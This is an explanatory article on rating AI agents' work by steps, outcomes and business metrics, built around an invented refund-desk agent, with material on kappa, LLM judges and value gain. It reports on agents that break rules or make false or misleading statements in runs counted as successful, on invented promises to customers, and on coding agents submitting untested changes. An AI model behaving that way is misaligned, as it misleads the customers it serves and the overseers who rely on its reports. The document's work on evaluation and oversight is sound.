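# Judging AI agents' work in parts, and turning the ratings into business metrics

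## Steps, outcomes and business metrics: the three levels of judgment

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, usually through software tools, such as looking up a record, sending a message or moving money. People who use agents judge them by individual steps, by the result of a task, or by figures that cover thousands of tasks. Judgments at these three levels can conflict.

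Take an invented example, an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. Its work on each case has five parts:

1. understanding the request
2. finding the order
3. deciding under the refund policy
4. issuing the refund
5. telling the customer what it did

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives a research agent much the same job at a simulated refund desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm that the customer qualifies before any money moves, refund the exact amount, and write a reply that claims nothing beyond the records. The software issues the refund even if the agent skips the eligibility check, as a real payments service would, so a correct refund doesn't prove that the agent followed the required steps.

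A *trajectory* is the full record of an attempt, including its messages, actions, tool results and final output. A *step* is one action or message in the trajectory. Finding an order may take one step, or six if the customer mistyped the order number. A *unit* is any part of the work that gets its own rating. It can be a step, a longer stretch such as finding the order, a claim in the closing message, or a criterion such as courtesy. The *outcome* is the state of the world at the end of the task, measured against what somebody wanted.

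A *business metric* is a quantity that an organisation manages by, such as the share of cases resolved or the cost per resolved case. The electronics retailer Best Buy tracks how often it transfers callers between departments and the share of calls resolved without a human agent. According to PYMNTS's *Best Buy Uses AI to Stop Passing Customers Around*, the company cut transfers and raised the share resolved without a human by more than 50%.

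### One case, three verdicts

Suppose a customer asks for an 80-dollar refund on a pair of headphones 41 days after delivery, but the shop allows refunds only within 30 days. The agent understands the request and finds the order. It then wrongly decides that the customer qualifies, issues the refund and truthfully reports that the money is on its way. The customer gives the chat five stars and never writes again, so the shop counts the case as resolved.

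A rater who goes through the five units marks the policy decision as wrong, while one who asks only whether the customer got what they wanted marks the outcome as good. The monthly figures include one more case resolved at low cost, and the 80 dollars appear in a different budget, if at all.

The outcome looks worse once what the shop wants is also considered. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous retail cases, separately rates whether the agent can justify its use of the policy, whether the resolution fits the request, and how well it serves the customer and the company. A satisfaction rating alone would miss the problem. The scoring guide in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) passes the satisfaction item whenever the customer shows no displeasure at the end of the call, and the headphones customer showed none. The levels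 can also disagree in the opposite direction, since an agent that correctly refuses the refund may get a one-star rating and three more angry messages.

Such disagreements are common in tests. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and then checked the successful runs for broken rules, false statements and ignored customer wishes. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the successful runs contained at least one such violation. Excluding these runs also changed the ranking. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 initially led Kimi-K2-Thinking with a success rate of 68% against 61%, but once any violation disqualified a run, it trailed with 16% against 27%.

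*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required procedure. For example, an agent might file a customer's dispute correctly but never mention that the bank also needs written confirmation. Part of the gap arises because failing any one requirement, however minor, fails the whole procedure.

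### Judging whole and judging in parts

A *holistic judgment* is one overall rating of a piece of work, such as a supervisor's four out of five for the headphones chat. A *decomposed judgment* consists of separate ratings of several units, which a stated rule then combines. In the headphones case, the ratings are pass, pass, fail, pass and pass. These ratings don't determine which rule is right, and the agent's score depends on that choice: it is 80% if the rule takes the share of passes, but zero if one failure fails the case.

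Holistic judgment differs from judging outcomes, because both steps and outcomes can be judged either as a whole or in parts. A supervisor can form one overall impression of an entire trajectory, including its missteps, and a checker can judge an outcome's amount, payment method and date separately.

### The raters

Experts, such as the shop's own refund specialists, know the policy and cost the most. Crowd workers, whom companies recruit online and usually pay by the piece, cost less and depend more on their instructions. Many projects use people who fall between these two groups in expertise and cost. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, used 25 trained annotators and reviewers. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

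Users also rate agents through stars, surveys and complaints. They know best whether they are satisfied, but the headphones customer had no reason to check the refund policy. Survey responses also arrive slowly and may over-represent the very happy and the very unhappy, according to Market Business News' *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*. Free-text comments give more detail. *AutoLibra*, a method for building agent metrics, turns comments such as a complaint that an agent clicked a disabled button into defined criteria that later raters can apply.

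An *LLM judge* is a language model that rates another model's work in place of a person. It receives all or part of a trajectory and instructions, often a checklist, and returns labels, usually with reasons. Much of its appeal is its low price. Human labeling of the 305 tasks in OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 hours, while the best LLM judge rated the same tasks for about $250. The judge matched the human label on whether the agent had completed a given subgoal (an intermediate state that the task requires) 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human. It did much worse at judging whether a single step had made progress, scoring 74.7 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the human labels, compared with 94.1 for a second human.

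LLM judges also have known biases. Mohammadi lists earlier studies in which they favoured an answer for its position or length, or because they had written it themselves. Their accuracy also depends heavily on what they are given to read. At the simulated refund desk, Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs, such as a refund without the eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often. When the same model was given the whole record and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. This result comes from one model at one simulated desk, but any judge that sees only the reply cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged.

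### Agreement, and why it is not accuracy

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often independent raters give the same label. The plain percentage flatters raters when one label is much more common than the other, since two people who mark nearly everything "right" without reading it will nearly always agree. *Cohen's kappa*, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

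Pₒ is the raters' actual agreement. Pₑ is the agreement they would reach by chance if each assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose raters A and B practise on two invented sets of 100 policy decisions, one with many wrong decisions and one with few.

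| | Many wrong decisions | Few wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark "right" | 80 | 90 |
| Both mark "wrong" | 10 | 0 |
| Only A marks "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Only B marks "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement (Pₒ) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement (Pₑ) | 0.745 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.61 | −0.05 |

In the case with many wrong decisions, each rater marks 85 decisions "right" and 15 "wrong". By chance, both would choose "right" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and "wrong" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so they would agree with probability 0.745. They actually agree on 90% of decisions, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. In the case with few wrong decisions, the raters also agree 90% of the time, but kappa falls below zero because they never agree that a decision is wrong.

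This happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents. One LLM judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human raters on file reading but −0.01 on damage to the system environment, where violations were so rare that a few disagreements greatly lowered kappa. In *Interrater reliability*, McHugh (2012) puts little confidence in ratings with a kappa below 0.60. But she also doubts the assumption behind kappa that raters guess at random, and advises researchers to calculate both kappa and percent agreement.

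Agreement among people is a better standard for an LLM judge than any fixed threshold. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses this standard, comparing the judge's kappa with the kappas between pairs of human experts. Human agreement can be high, as in OSWorld-Pro, where independent raters' kappas ranged from 0.847 on whether a subgoal was feasible to 0.987 on which subgoal a step was aimed at. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median kappa of 0.78 between LLM judges and human experts in medicine across ten studies.

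None of these figures measures accuracy. Two raters who both believe that the shop allows refunds for 60 days will agree on the headphones case and both be wrong. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that a label is right, although disagreement on a yes-or-no question with a right answer does prove that one label is wrong. Cohen remarked, as McHugh recalls, that raters typically have "no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

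Repeated votes by one model have the same weakness. Mohammadi ran a judge three times on each trajectory and took the majority verdict. The faults included 50 invented promises to customers, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The vote missed 42 of them, and in 32 of those all three runs had passed the trajectory. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out that a judge can also rank work much as people do and still be too strict by a constant amount, which correlation cannot reveal.

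To measure how accurate ratings are, someone has to compare them with trusted answers. Mohammadi had these because the faults were planted. Yu and colleagues used an expert's labels on 120 runs, and their LLM judge matched 88.3% of the labels. That figure is probably high because they had used the same runs to refine the judge, and it also depends on the expert's labels being correct.

### Two complaints

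Researchers studying mathematical reasoning had earlier compared training on feedback about each step (process supervision) with training on feedback about only the final result (outcome supervision). For agents, two complaints motivate the interest in whether to judge steps or results.

One problem with outcome scores is that they don't show why an attempt failed. If the shop learns only that a refund was wrong, the agent may have misread the request, opened the wrong order, misapplied the policy or entered the wrong amount, and each error needs a different fix. Wang and colleagues make this point about long computer tasks, which average 9.2 subgoals in their benchmark. If the score depends on a finished file, an agent that fails at the first subgoal gets zero, and so does one that fails at the ninth.

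A refund case in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) has the same problem. A customer wants two orders refunded, each to the payment method used for the other, or to the original methods if the shop does not allow that. The agent acts on the first request before working out what the policy permits, drops the alternative, and says it has processed the return. An outcome check would record the failure, but the cause is visible only in the trajectory.

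Some failures do not show in the final state of the accounts. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands far more than the agent may offer. In a wrong reply, the agent claims to have passed the request to Finance. No money moves, and the fault lies entirely in what the agent told the customer.

The opposite complaint is that step scores do not show whether the work was worth anything. In OSWorld-Pro, 80.0% of the steps that Qwen 3.8 27B took towards feasible subgoals made progress, yet the model completed every feasible subgoal in only 32.1% of tasks. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the figures were 78.9% and 74.8%. An LLM judge supplied these labels and was weak at judging progress, so the difference of about one point between the step scores means little. The gap in finished tasks is far too large to dismiss for that reason. A manager who compared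 only the step scores would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5.6-Sol, which finished more than twice as many tasks.

The refund agent passed four of the five units in the headphones case but gave away 80 dollars. To use those five ratings, the shop has to know which parts of the work to rate and what a rating of one part means. It also has to know when splitting the judgment makes its raters more accurate and when it makes them less accurate, and how to add the ratings up into a figure it can manage by without hiding the policy decision that went wrong.

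## What makes a part of the work judgeable

A rater can cut an agent's work into parts in at least five ways, and what the rater can notice depends on the cut.

| Cut | Example at the refund desk | What the rater sees | What the cut leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Opening an order record | One action and its immediate result | Actions that the agent never took, and what the actions achieve together |
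| Subgoal | The right order found | A stretch of the trajectory and the state it ends in | Side effects, and often the route |
| Factual claim | "Your refund is on its way" | One statement and the records that bear on it | What the message implies or omits |
| Error span | A wrong date, highlighted in the reply | The whole text, in which the rater marks faults | Missing content, and anything done well |
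| Quality criterion | Courtesy | The whole attempt, with one question to answer | Anything for which nobody wrote a criterion |

A single step often contains more than one thing to judge, even though actions look like the natural unit because software records them one at a time. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model labeled 947,383 steps with up to three distinct behaviors each and found an average of 1.97 per step. If the refund agent reasons about the policy and calls the payment tool in the same step, a rating of "wrong" doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

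Error spans come from research on translation. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), raters highlighted every faulty stretch of a translated text and marked it as minor or major. A sentence that the translator skipped leaves nothing to highlight, so the method has a special tag for omissions. Spans are also awkward to count. In one German translation, a wrong verb led to a wrong auxiliary, so a single mistake took up two spans. Two groups of raters using the same method on the same texts marked 0.45 and 1.00 spans per segment.

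Criteria can cover almost anything, including omissions, if someone thinks of them beforehand. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an LLM judge that scores web agents against a list of criteria for each task. No list could name every unrequested action an agent might take, such as buying a warranty, so their judge checks the trajectory again for side effects.

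### Four tests

There is no standard definition of a judgeable unit. Even the "atomic fact", the basic unit of much automated fact-checking, rarely gets a rigorous definition, as *Molecular Facts* (2024) points out. Four tests catch most of the trouble that raters run into:

1. The rater can see the evidence.
2. Somebody can state the standard without referring to the rest of the task.
3. The rater knows how the unit depends on earlier units.
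4. A failure points to something that somebody can fix.

The least controversial requirement is that the evidence be visible. Mohammadi's judge could not have found a skipped eligibility check from the reply alone, however the question was worded. But evidence buried in a long record may be almost as useless as missing evidence. Rosset and colleagues had people rate web trajectories, then showed them the LLM judge's reasoning. The raters reversed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure, after the judge identified a failure they had missed. Some raters may have deferred to the judge. Still, it helps to give raters the relevant evidence for each unit, just as this judge selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

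A standard that a rater can apply without knowing the rest of the case protects the rating from hindsight. If a rater has to know how the case ended before rating the policy decision, that rating becomes a second rating of the outcome. Every standard still needs some context, since a rater can't apply a 30-day limit without the delivery date. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a sensible limit for fact-checking, which is that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict between true and false. By that rule, the policy unit should include the delivery date but not the customer's greeting.

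Parts can be judgeable even if they depend on each other, as in a refund case, where every part feeds the next. But unless someone has worked out how they depend on each other, the agent may lose points repeatedly for one early error. Rosset and colleagues designed their scoring to prevent this. They attribute roughly half of their judge's gain in agreement with people to better-designed criteria, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

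The requirement that a failure be fixable is the most debatable. A shop would want to know that its agent lies to customers even if nobody yet knew how to stop it. For diagnosis, though, a unit is worth judging only if its failure narrows the search for a cause. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) presents a method for building agent tasks that links each failure to a named criterion. Developers can use these labels to clean their data and design new tasks. Rosset and colleagues also separate avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, from obstacles, such as an item that has sold out.

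### The five refund units

The refund agent's five units do fairly well, provided that the shop words their standards carefully.

| Unit | Evidence | Standard | Depends on | A failure suggests a fault in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Customer's messages, agent's summary | The summary matches what the customer asked for | Nothing earlier | The instructions for reading requests |
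| Finding the order | Search results, opened record | The record matches the customer and the item | The request as understood | The search tool or its use |
| Deciding under the policy | Delivery date, policy text, decision | The decision follows from the date and the policy | The order found | The policy text or the reasoning about it |
| Issuing the refund | Payment log | Payments match the decision | The decision made | The call to the payment tool |
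| Telling the customer | Reply, payment log | The reply matches the log | The payments made | The instructions for replies |

Understanding the request is the hardest part to judge, because the rater cannot see how the agent interpreted the request unless the agent writes it down. Otherwise, the rater has to infer this from which order the agent opens, and cannot tell a misread request from a bad search. The shop could solve this by having the agent summarize each request before it searches.

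In the headphones case, the unit for issuing the refund passed even though the shop did not owe the money, because its standard is that the payment matches the agent's decision. If the standard had been that customers receive what the policy allows, the one policy mistake would have failed two units, and the shop might have looked for a fault in its payment tool. The standard also covers refusals, since making no payment after a refusal is a pass. The drawback is that a manager may read the pass as approval of the refund.

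### Omissions, searches and impossible subgoals

The list of units to judge has to come from the task, before anyone reads the trajectory. If an agent issues a refund without opening the policy, a rater who goes through the trajectory action by action may find nothing wrong, because the missing check is not among the actions. Reading the trajectory first can also skew the criteria. When a model wrote the criteria and scored them in one step, it tailored them to what the agent had done (Rosset et al.).

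When the models wrote lists in advance, they often added requirements that the task never stated, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. Agents then lost points for leaving out work that nobody had requested. "Opens the policy" could be such a criterion if the shop already gives the agent the policy in its instructions. "Decides in line with the policy" is safer, unless the shop specifically wants to check that the agent opens the policy, for example because it changes every week. A list can also omit the question that decides the case, even if every unit in it is well formed.

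Exploration is difficult to judge for a different reason. Suppose a customer mistypes an order number, and the agent opens two wrong orders before it finds the right one. Whether the first look-up was a mistake depends on what the agent knew at the time and what it did with the result. A single look-up therefore can't be judged on its own, but the whole search can be judged by whether it found the right order. In OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues labeled such steps one at a time and needed a special rule for checks. A check normally counts as no progress, but it may count as progress if it reveals that the previous approach was wrong or changes the next action. The rule is workable, but the rater has to look ahead to apply it. The refund shop would do better to rate the whole search as one unit and count its steps separately as a measure of efficiency.

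Some subgoals turn out to be impossible. If the customer bought the headphones from another shop, there is no order to find, and it would be unfair to mark the agent as having failed. Rosset and colleagues score process and outcome separately, so an agent that reaches the right product and then meets a login wall gets full credit for its process, while the outcome still counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues instead judge at every step whether the subgoal is feasible. Under their guidelines, when a file is missing, creating a substitute does not make the subgoal feasible, but fetching the same file from another suitable place does.

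With either approach, the rater must tell whether a subgoal was impossible or the agent gave up on it too early. Rosset and colleagues count giving up after a single failed attempt as the agent's fault. OSWorld-Pro provides the best available figures on how well people and models can tell the difference.

### What OSWorld-Pro's raters could agree on

Of the benchmark's 305 computer tasks, 117 involve applications that other benchmarks rarely use, 109 need at least four applications, and 79 run on unusual versions of Linux or its graphical interface. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, split each task into subgoals. The instructions required each subgoal to have one objective, need one application, and allow only a yes-or-no verdict on completion. People then removed overlaps, filled gaps, and dropped tasks whose later subgoals did not depend on the earlier ones, leaving 2,814 subgoals.

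For each step of a trajectory, annotators answered four questions in a fixed order:

1. Which subgoal does the step target?
2. Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Does the step make progress towards it?
4. Does the step complete it?

If the subgoal was not feasible, the answers on progress and completion also had to be "no". A reviewer labeled the same steps without seeing the annotator's answers, and the task went back for rework if the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps. This produced 67,264 labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps. The 5,000 hours of labeling averaged about 18 minutes per step.

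The table compares the annotators with the reviewers, and both with the best LLM judge, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning effort.

| Question | Kappa between two people | Macro-F1, second person | Macro-F1, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Completion | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Feasibility | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The F1 for "no" combines the share of a judge's "no" labels that are correct with the share of real "no" cases that it finds. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. People answered "yes" (the targeted subgoal is feasible) at 84.7% of steps. A judge that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of about 92 for "yes" and zero for "no", and so a macro-F1 of about 46. The LLM judge's score of 61.9 is closer to that than to a second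 person's score.

People agreed least on feasibility and progress, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these questions are more subjective. Their examples suggest that raters can lack evidence for feasibility and a clear standard for progress. A menu option can seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu, and if the agent never opened it, the trajectory doesn't show whether the option is there. If a step adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug, a rater can defend either answer about progress. By contrast, the screen usually shows the target and whether a subgoal is complete.

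The judge's errors on feasibility also lean toward calling the subgoal feasible. It answered "infeasible" at 5.1% of steps, while people did so at 15.3%. More reasoning made this worse. With reasoning switched off, the same model answered "infeasible" at 9.7% of steps and scored 67.5. Perhaps the judge thinks of more possible ways forward when it reasons longer, but the experiment did not test that. Mistakes on the earlier question cannot explain the low score, because the score includes only steps where the judge had identified the target correctly.

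The feasibility label is still useful because a company that pays for each step can use it to measure how many steps an agent spends on infeasible subgoals. By the benchmark's count, which relies on the LLM judge, Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

### How fine to cut

Raters tend to agree less as categories become finer. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts what agents do into 10 broad actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrow categories. For example, the broad action "evaluating" contains "evaluating without ground truth", which contains "recognize knowledge boundary". Two people labeled, at all three levels, 90 quotes from trajectories. Their kappa was 0.814 for the broad actions, 0.436 for the sub-actions and 0.268 for the narrow categories, where they chose the same label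 30% of the time.

Agreement between translation raters declines in the same way. Kocmi and colleagues compared two groups of experts who marked errors in the same texts. The groups' marks overlapped for 50.2% of errors, overlapped and matched in severity for 23.7%, and overlapped and matched in both severity and category for 10.0%. One group marked more than six times as many errors as the other, so these figures reflect different marking habits as well as real uncertainty.

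Better instructions can recover part of the lost agreement. In an earlier round of Gao and colleagues' work, two of the authors labeled 15 sentences from research papers and reached a kappa of 0.53 on actions and 0.48 on sub-actions. They spent an hour and a half on the disagreements and wrote rules for the borderline cases. On 20 new sentences, kappa rose to 0.87 and 0.72. The samples are tiny, but the gain suggests some of the disagreement came from vague definitions.

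Agreement between LLM judges can make narrow categories look more reliable than they are. Three models labeled ten trajectories with the narrow categories, and the kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.59 to 0.76. The kappas between the same models and a human rater, measured on a separate set of 36 quotes, were only 0.27 to 0.33. The models seem to interpret the categories similarly to one another but differently from people.

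Yet narrow labels are often more useful for deciding what to fix. Using them, Gao and colleagues found a pattern in which a coding agent recognizes that it cannot test its change and submits it anyway. The pattern occurred in 4 of 16 failed attempts and 1 of 16 successful ones, which is suggestive at best. A developer could respond by blocking untested submissions, but could not get that idea from the broad label "evaluating". For the refund shop, a reasonable compromise is to score the five broad units and have raters add a short note on the cause of each failure. The shop can then count "wrong policy decision" in its statistics and keep "counted from the order date" as a note until raters show that they can assign such causes consistently.

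### Claims cut from their context

Fact-checkers divide work the most finely, splitting a text into small claims and checking each against the evidence. The benefit is clearest when true claims surround a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a biomedical sentence that makes two correct claims about a gene and an incorrect one about its effect on a type of nerve cell. A checker accepted the whole sentence but rejected the incorrect claim after the sentence was split. A refund agent might likewise write, "I found your order, you are within the 30-day limit, and your money is on its way." If the order arrived 41 days ago, only the second claim is false.

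Splitting can also change what a claim means. "If you return the headphones by Friday, we will refund 80 dollars" contains the words "we will refund 80 dollars", which are an unconditional promise on their own. The usual remedy is to rewrite each fragment so that it stands alone. However, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that restoring a fact's context conflicts with isolating it, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the rewriting can introduce errors. Some fragments cannot be rewritten to stand alone, so the procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows the answer "Cannot be decontextualized". *The Warrant Gap* avoids rewriting by gathering evidence for each fragment and then scoring that evidence against the full claim. The refund shop can do something similar by highlighting one claim at a time within the complete reply.

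Even a perfect split of a message into claims misses what readers infer from it. An agent that rejects a refund and writes "your refund request has been processed" has told the truth and misled the customer. The survey *SoK* (2026) treats this as a limit of formal fact-checking. It also calls the evidence on splitting claims mixed, because splitting adds noise that works against its gains in accuracy. It found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees a split preserves truth.

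The number of claims in a text is partly arbitrary. *Molecular Facts* cites a comparison in which one method extracted an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another 32.9. A sentence about an athlete who won a medal at the 1986 European Championships can count as one claim or as three, covering the medal, the event and the year. The share of true claims therefore depends on how the text is split. Some fragments, such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" in *DecMetrics*, are neither true nor false, so raters need a label for those.

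### Units drawn from comments

All these schemes fix the units before the rating starts. *AutoLibra* instead derives them from people's comments on an agent's work. An annotator reads a trajectory and writes a free-form comment, which takes less than five minutes. A language model then splits the comment into points, links each point to the behavior it refers to, and marks it as positive or negative. For example, one user complained that a web agent "did not choose iPhone 14/15", and the model linked this to the moment when the agent picked an iPhone 16 Pro from a menu.

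Another model then groups similar points from many trajectories into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behavior. The iPhone complaint went under "element interaction accuracy". An LLM judge rates every trajectory on every metric as positive, negative or not applicable. Finally, a model matches these ratings with the original comments. *Coverage* is the share of people's points that match a rating, and *redundancy* is the share of ratings that match nothing anyone said. *AutoLibra* tries sets of metrics of different sizes and keeps the least redundant set whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best. Most collections needed six to ten metrics. Coverage reached 88% on two sets of web tasks but only 60% on simulated social encounters.

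The resulting units can be easier to act on than the ones experts define. For one set of web tasks, experts had attributed 44% of failures to the agent getting stuck in navigation. *AutoLibra* split this category into poor recovery from errors, repeated actions, inaccurate navigation and trouble with access barriers. People who checked samples of its work approved 95% of the links between comments and behavior and 92% of the judge's ratings. They did not check the grouping because that would have taken too long.

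The method can find only what the commenters notice. The same experts had blamed 25% of failures on agents misreading the screen, but *AutoLibra* produced no metric for this. It works from behavior alone, and its annotators had read the trajectories as text, without screenshots. Low redundancy can also be misleading, since a comment contains only one or two points on average and may omit a real fault. At the refund desk, customers' comments would probably yield units for speed, courtesy and clarity. The headphones customer would never have complained about the policy decision, so that unit has to come from the shop's refund specialists or from the policy itself.

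## What a rating of a step asserts

Two raters can agree on everything the agent did in a step and still label it differently, because "good" can mean at least five things:

1. *Correctness*: the step follows from its inputs.
2. *Compliance*: the step breaks no rule.
3. *Progress*: the step brings the task closer to its goal.
4. *Value gain*: the step makes eventual success more likely.
5. *Endorsement*: an informed overseer would approve the step before knowing the result.

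Researchers have no common vocabulary for these meanings. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the criteria for judging language models' reasoning and proposes a scheme that helps define correctness. A step that copies the delivery date wrongly from the order record is ungrounded, and a step that draws the wrong conclusion from the right date is invalid. Both are incorrect given their inputs. But a step that reasons soundly from a date that an earlier step got wrong is correct given its input.

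Compliance is separate because, as at Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, an agent can pay the right amount and still skip a required check.

To judge progress, the rater needs some idea of what a solution looks like. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers. The step 5 + 7 = 12 is progress if it belongs to a correct solution, such as one that continues with 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Measuring value gain doesn't require a known solution, only a way to recognize success at the end.

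Endorsement depends on what the overseer knows. At the refund desk, a suitable overseer knows the policy and can read the shop's records and the trajectory so far, but can't see what happens later. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of restriction on solutions to mathematical problems. It compares LLM judges that rate each step from only the question and the earlier steps with judges that see the whole solution. On grade-school problems, the model Qwen2.5-72B matched human labels of correctness 92.9% of the time without the later steps and 74.7% with them. The gap was smaller for labels of relevance, which it matched 90.3% of the time without the later steps and 88.9% with them. The two set-ups also used different prompting strategies, so hindsight may not explain the whole difference.

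### Estimating the chance of success

Value gain has a formal definition. Let V be the probability that the agent will eventually succeed from a given point. The value gain of a step is then

V(after) − V(before)

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses "progress" for this quantity, which is known in reinforcement learning as the advantage. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses "promise" for the expected success after an action. Readers have to check what "progress" means in each paper.

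Nobody can observe V directly, so evaluators usually estimate it by stopping the agent at some point, letting it finish the task from there many times, and counting the successes. If K of N continuations succeed, the estimate is K/N. In the headphones case, success means the agent refuses the refund and truthfully tells the customer so. The table gives invented counts for ten continuations from each point.

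| Point in the case | Successes | Estimated V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | |
| After understanding the request | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| After finding the order | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| After the wrong policy decision | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| After issuing the refund | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| After telling the customer | Case over | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only one continuation succeeded after the wrong decision, and in it the agent reread the policy before paying. Issuing the refund removed that last chance of success, so the refund unit has a negative value gain, even though it passed when judged on whether the payment matched the decision.

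The changes add up to −0.6, which is the final result (0) minus the starting V (0.6). This is true of any trajectory, because the values in between cancel out. Value gain therefore divides the result among the steps, which a list of correct and incorrect steps can't do.

Estimates from only a few continuations are rough. The standard error is √(V(1 − V)/N), or about 0.14 when V is 0.7 and N is 10. The two gains of 0.1 could easily be chance, but the drop of 0.7 is far too large to be. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 continuations from that one point. Researchers usually use fewer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran eight per step in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* and acknowledged that the resulting estimates were crude. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends recording K successes in N trials instead of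 treating K/N as the true probability.

Even eight continuations per step take a lot of compute. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ten-step solution needs 80 runs. For a refund agent, the runs also need a simulated shop, since nobody can replay a real payment.

Many projects then turn the counts into yes-or-no labels. Zhang and colleagues count a step as correct if any of its eight continuations reaches the right answer, and stricter thresholds gave them worse results. This rule would label the wrong policy decision in the table as correct, because one continuation in ten repaired it.

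### The continuing agent

A step's value gain can change depending on which agent continues from it. Suppose a stronger agent makes K independent attempts from each point and always keeps the best. Setlur and colleagues give its chance of success as 1 − (1 − V)^K, where V is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The wrong policy decision lowers V from 0.8 to 0.1, but with 32 attempts the chance of success falls only from almost 1 to 0.97, so the mistake seems nearly harmless. A very weak agent that grants every refund would fail whether it started before or after that decision, so the value gain would be zero.

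The same pattern appears when continuations are used to locate mistakes. Ding and colleagues compared the first error found this way with the first error people had marked in mathematical solutions. Models that struggled with a problem tended to fail even when continuing from correct steps, which placed the error too early. Capable models often repaired a mistake and reached the right answer, which placed it too late.

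Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how often labels from continuations match human labels of correctness. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of mathematical steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. They then used an LLM judge to find continuations that had succeeded only by correcting the step, and counted those as failures. This raised agreement to between 67% and 71%.

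Xie and colleagues treat the mismatch as noise, which is fair if the label is meant to record correctness. But a wrong step that the agent nearly always repairs still leaves a good chance of success. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) avoids the conflict by giving each step two labels, one for correctness and one for value.

For diagnosis, the refund shop should have its own agent continue the task after the step, because the shop wants to know how the step affects its own cases. Setlur and colleagues recommend using a different agent, but their recommendation is for training.

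### Cases on which the meanings disagree

The next table applies all five meanings to single steps at the refund desk. It assumes the shop's rules require the agent to check the delivery date before approving a refund.

| Step | Correct | Compliant | Progress | Value gain | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts the price into euros, accurately but for no reason | Yes | Yes | No | None | No |
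| Misreads 41 days as 14, but corrects this before deciding | No | Yes | No | Small loss | No |
| Approves a refund without checking the date, and the customer happens to qualify | No | No | Yes | Gain | No |
| Concludes that the misread 14 days are within the limit | Yes | No | No | Small loss | No |
| Searches by email address and finds nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Loss | Yes |

The currency conversion shows why correctness is a poor stand-in for usefulness: an agent could take any number of correct steps without getting anywhere.

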